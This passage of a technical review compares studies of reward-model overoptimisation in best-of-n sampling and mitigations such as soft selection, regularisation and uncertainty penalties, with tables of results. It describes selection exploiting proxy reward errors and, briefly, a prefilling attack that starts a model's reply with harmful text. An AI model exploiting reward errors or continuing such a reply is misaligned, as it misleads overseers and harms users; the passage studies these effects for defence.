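The turning points varied between runs, and the paper plots them but doesn't list them. In some runs, true quality fell from the first added sample, so the best choice was n = 1. In others, it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. A rise followed by a fall was easiest to see with less training data, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest that when a proxy is trained on more data, its errors may appear at once. That would be surprising, because Aouad and colleagues found higher peaks with more comparisons. With proxies this small, differences between seeds may explain much of the variation.

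### Choosing n from known true scores

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores can come from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a reward quantile u and estimates the average true quality t(u) at each quantile. It then looks for the n that satisfies

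$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below about the 1 − 1/n quantile and positive above it. When n increases slightly, answers below that point lose probability and answers above it gain. The equation holds when the resulting gains and losses in true quality cancel. This happens at low points as well as peaks, so anyone who uses the method should check which one it has found.

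The calibration needs to be done only once, but to locate a turning point near n = 1,000, the set must include enough answers from the top 0.1% of the ranking. The method also gives a single n for all prompts. In the first table, the best n is 8 for the easier question and 40 for the harder one with the same exploit, so no single n is best for both.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested what they describe as essentially the same method on multiple-choice science questions. They paired a model that reads text and images with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and used 200 questions with known answers to choose how much weight to give its scores. When the reward model favoured the right option 40% of the time or less, which is about what guessing achieves, the best weight was zero, meaning its scores were ignored. When they also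 allowed negative weights, accuracy rose again for very poor reward models, because a reward model that is usually wrong helps to rule out options.

### A decoding method that uses gradients

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-n on MMLU-Pro, a demanding set of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored them. As the number of samples increased from 2 to 4, 8, 32 and 48, the proxy score kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell.

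They compared this with their own method, which uses the reward model's gradients while the language model writes the answer. The method monitors the language model's uncertainty about its next token. When uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the method inserts the token that would raise the reward most according to the gradient, and the language model continues from there. It tries this up to eight times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest proxy score. As they increased the number of tries from one to eight, accuracy kept rising, while the proxy score rose moderately and then levelled off.

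| Procedure | MMLU-Pro, 8B model | MMLU-Pro, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 44.1% | 39.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 52.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient-guided method | 54.0% | 44.6% |

The 3B model used a different, weaker reward model. The advantage over best-of-64 is only 1.5 points for the larger model and well within the variation between runs for the smaller one. Best-of-n had passed its peak on the larger model by n = 64 but was still about 8 points better than no selection.

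A method that uses gradients therefore doesn't necessarily find exploits sooner. But the gradients may not have protected accuracy here, because it was still 52.9% when Lin and Zhang removed them and kept only the selection among a few versions of each stretch. A search that compares a handful of short continuations rarely reaches the extreme scores where the reward model's errors matter most. The method also stopped raising the proxy score while best-of-n was still raising it, so it optimised less hard. Lin and Zhang would have to compare the two methods at equal proxy scores to find out whether gradients are safer.

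Gradients made a larger difference in a safety test, where an attacker starts the model's reply with harmful text so that the model will continue it. The attack succeeded 34% of the time against best-of-64, 26% against the full method, and 38% against the method without gradients. Safe continuations are probably rare after such an opening, so sampling seldom finds them, but a gradient can point towards them. Gradient-based search could likewise reach exploits that the reference model almost never writes.

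### Softer selection

Selecting less strictly can delay the fall. *Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the answer's score. At β = 0 this is ordinary sampling, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n. An answer that the reward model overrates can still be chosen, but not every time it has the highest score. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the loss in true quality. For plain best-of-n, the bound depends on the reward model's worst error, while for soft selection it depends on an average over all the errors, with large ones weighted more heavily.

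Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit of soft selection in an artificial case. They took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and altered the proxy so that, in the top 5% of its scores, better summaries scored lower. From about n = 50, soft selection with a well-chosen β gave roughly 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-n. In their tests with trained proxies, soft selection could match the quality of best-of-n at its best n. Someone who knows the best n could therefore get much the same result from best-of-n with fewer samples.

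Aminian and colleagues tried soft selection with up to 256 samples on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and had GPT-4o judge how harmless the selected answers were. With Beaver, a weak reward model for this task, harmlessness fell when the number of samples was large, and softening reduced the fall. They report no fall with the stronger ArmoRM. The effect with Beaver was small. Its plotted scores all lie between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ArmoRM's rise to about 0.85. The instructions to GPT-4o define the scores as 0, 1 and 2 but then ask for 1, 2 or 3, which may have added noise.

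Softening clearly lowers the quality of the selected answer when the reward model is right. If scores are expressed as quantiles, as in this experiment, the average rank of the selected answer levels off at about 1 − 1/β, however many samples it is chosen from. For β = 8 this is 87.5%, the same as for plain best-of-7. Drawing 64 samples with that setting would therefore give an average rank no higher than that of best-of-7, while plain best-of-64 would reach 98.5%.

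### A penalty for straying from typical answers

*Regularised best-of-n* also considers how probable an answer is under the reference model, or how far the whole selection has moved from it. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, an answer's probability adds to its score:

$$\beta\, r(y) + (\alpha-1)\log p(y)$$

Here r(y) is the proxy score and p(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y. If α is greater than 1, common answers get a bonus. An answer 100 times rarer than another has a log p that is 4.6 lower, so with α = 2 and β = 1 it needs a proxy score 4.6 points higher to make up the difference.

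On the science questions, plain sampling from the reference model was right 63.4% of the time, and always taking its most probable answer was right 66.1% of the time. Preferring typical answers thus gained up to 2.7 points even when the reward model was worthless. When the reward model was accurate, the best α was close to zero, so the method gave almost no weight to the reference model's probabilities. A fixed bonus for typical answers would have hurt in that case by penalizing correct answers that the reference model rarely gave.

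The more cautious selection rule by Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its theoretical guarantee, instead penalises the *chi-squared divergence* of the selection from the reference model. This takes the factor by which selection has multiplied each answer's probability, averages it over the selected answers and subtracts 1. For best-of-n it equals

$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} - 1$$

which is 1.3 at n = 4 but 31 at n = 64. The KL divergence rises only from 0.64 to 3.17 over the same range, so a chi-squared penalty is much harder on strong selection.

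Aminian and colleagues also tested this rule on their harmful prompts and found that it performed about as well as soft best-of-n, though it was harder to tune. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), quality in the original experiments no longer fell as n grew, but for most combinations of language model and reward model it hardly exceeded the best result from plain best-of-n. The penalty applies to every unusual answer, including those that the reward model scores correctly.

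### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues aim to penalise only answers for which the reward model's score is unreliable. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal state on the language model's ordinary answers to maths problems. The network is accurate on answers like those it was trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. They subtract its squared error from the proxy score, and best-of-n picks the answer with the highest result. This is a form of *pessimism*, the principle of assuming the worst about options whose value is uncertain.

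The team tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an OpenAssistant reward model. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

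The penalty greatly reduced the fall but didn't remove it. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with n, but in their table it drops 1.5 points from its peak.

In the last row, which uses no reward model, choosing the most familiar answer did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks. The reward model was such a poor guide that we can learn little from this experiment about how the penalty would work with a good one. Many questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, are multiple-choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below what guessing would achieve. Part of the fall may come from answers in the wrong format, which the answer check would mark as wrong and the penalty would count as unfamiliar. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty favours answers in the requested format.

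The network trains on the language model's ordinary answers, which also limits the exploits it can detect. It would probably not penalize a habit that many of these answers share, such as mild padding or agreement with the user. Rarer and more extreme exploits, which appear only at large n, are easier for it to detect.

If the reward model scores an unusual answer correctly, the penalty can discard the best sample. Suppose an original and correct proof scores 2.0 and has a penalty of 2.0, while a familiar wrong answer scores 1.0 and has a penalty of 0.5. After the penalties, the proof has 0 and the wrong answer has 0.5, so the wrong answer is selected. Yu and colleagues didn't test the method with an accurate reward model, so we don't know how much quality it would lose there. The method adds a modest amount of computation, about as much as scoring each answer a second time.

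### The turning points side by side

Most published results give only a range for the number of samples at which true quality starts to fall under plain best-of-n. The table's entries for Yu and colleagues include two small Skywork models that they also tested on GSM8K, and its entries for Aminian and colleagues include a third reward model, from the Tülu family.

| Study | Reward model | Task | Turning point | Measure of true quality |
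|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalaf and colleagues | Pythia, 44 million parameters | AlpacaFarm requests | Varies between runs; n = 1 is best in some | Larger reward model trained on human preferences |
| Lin and Zhang | Skywork, 8 billion | MMLU-Pro | Between 2 and 48 | Answer key |
| Yu and colleagues | OpenAssistant | GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard | Below 512 on all three | Answer key |
| Yu and colleagues | Skywork, 0.6 and 1 billion | GSM8K | Below 512 | Answer key |
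| Aminian and colleagues | Beaver, 7 billion | Prompts that invite harmful answers | Below 256 | GPT-4o's harmlessness score |
| Aminian and colleagues | Tülu, 13 billion | Same prompts | Below 256 | GPT-4o's harmlessness score |
| Aminian and colleagues | ArmoRM, 8 billion | Same prompts | **No fall reported** up to 256 | GPT-4o's harmlessness score |
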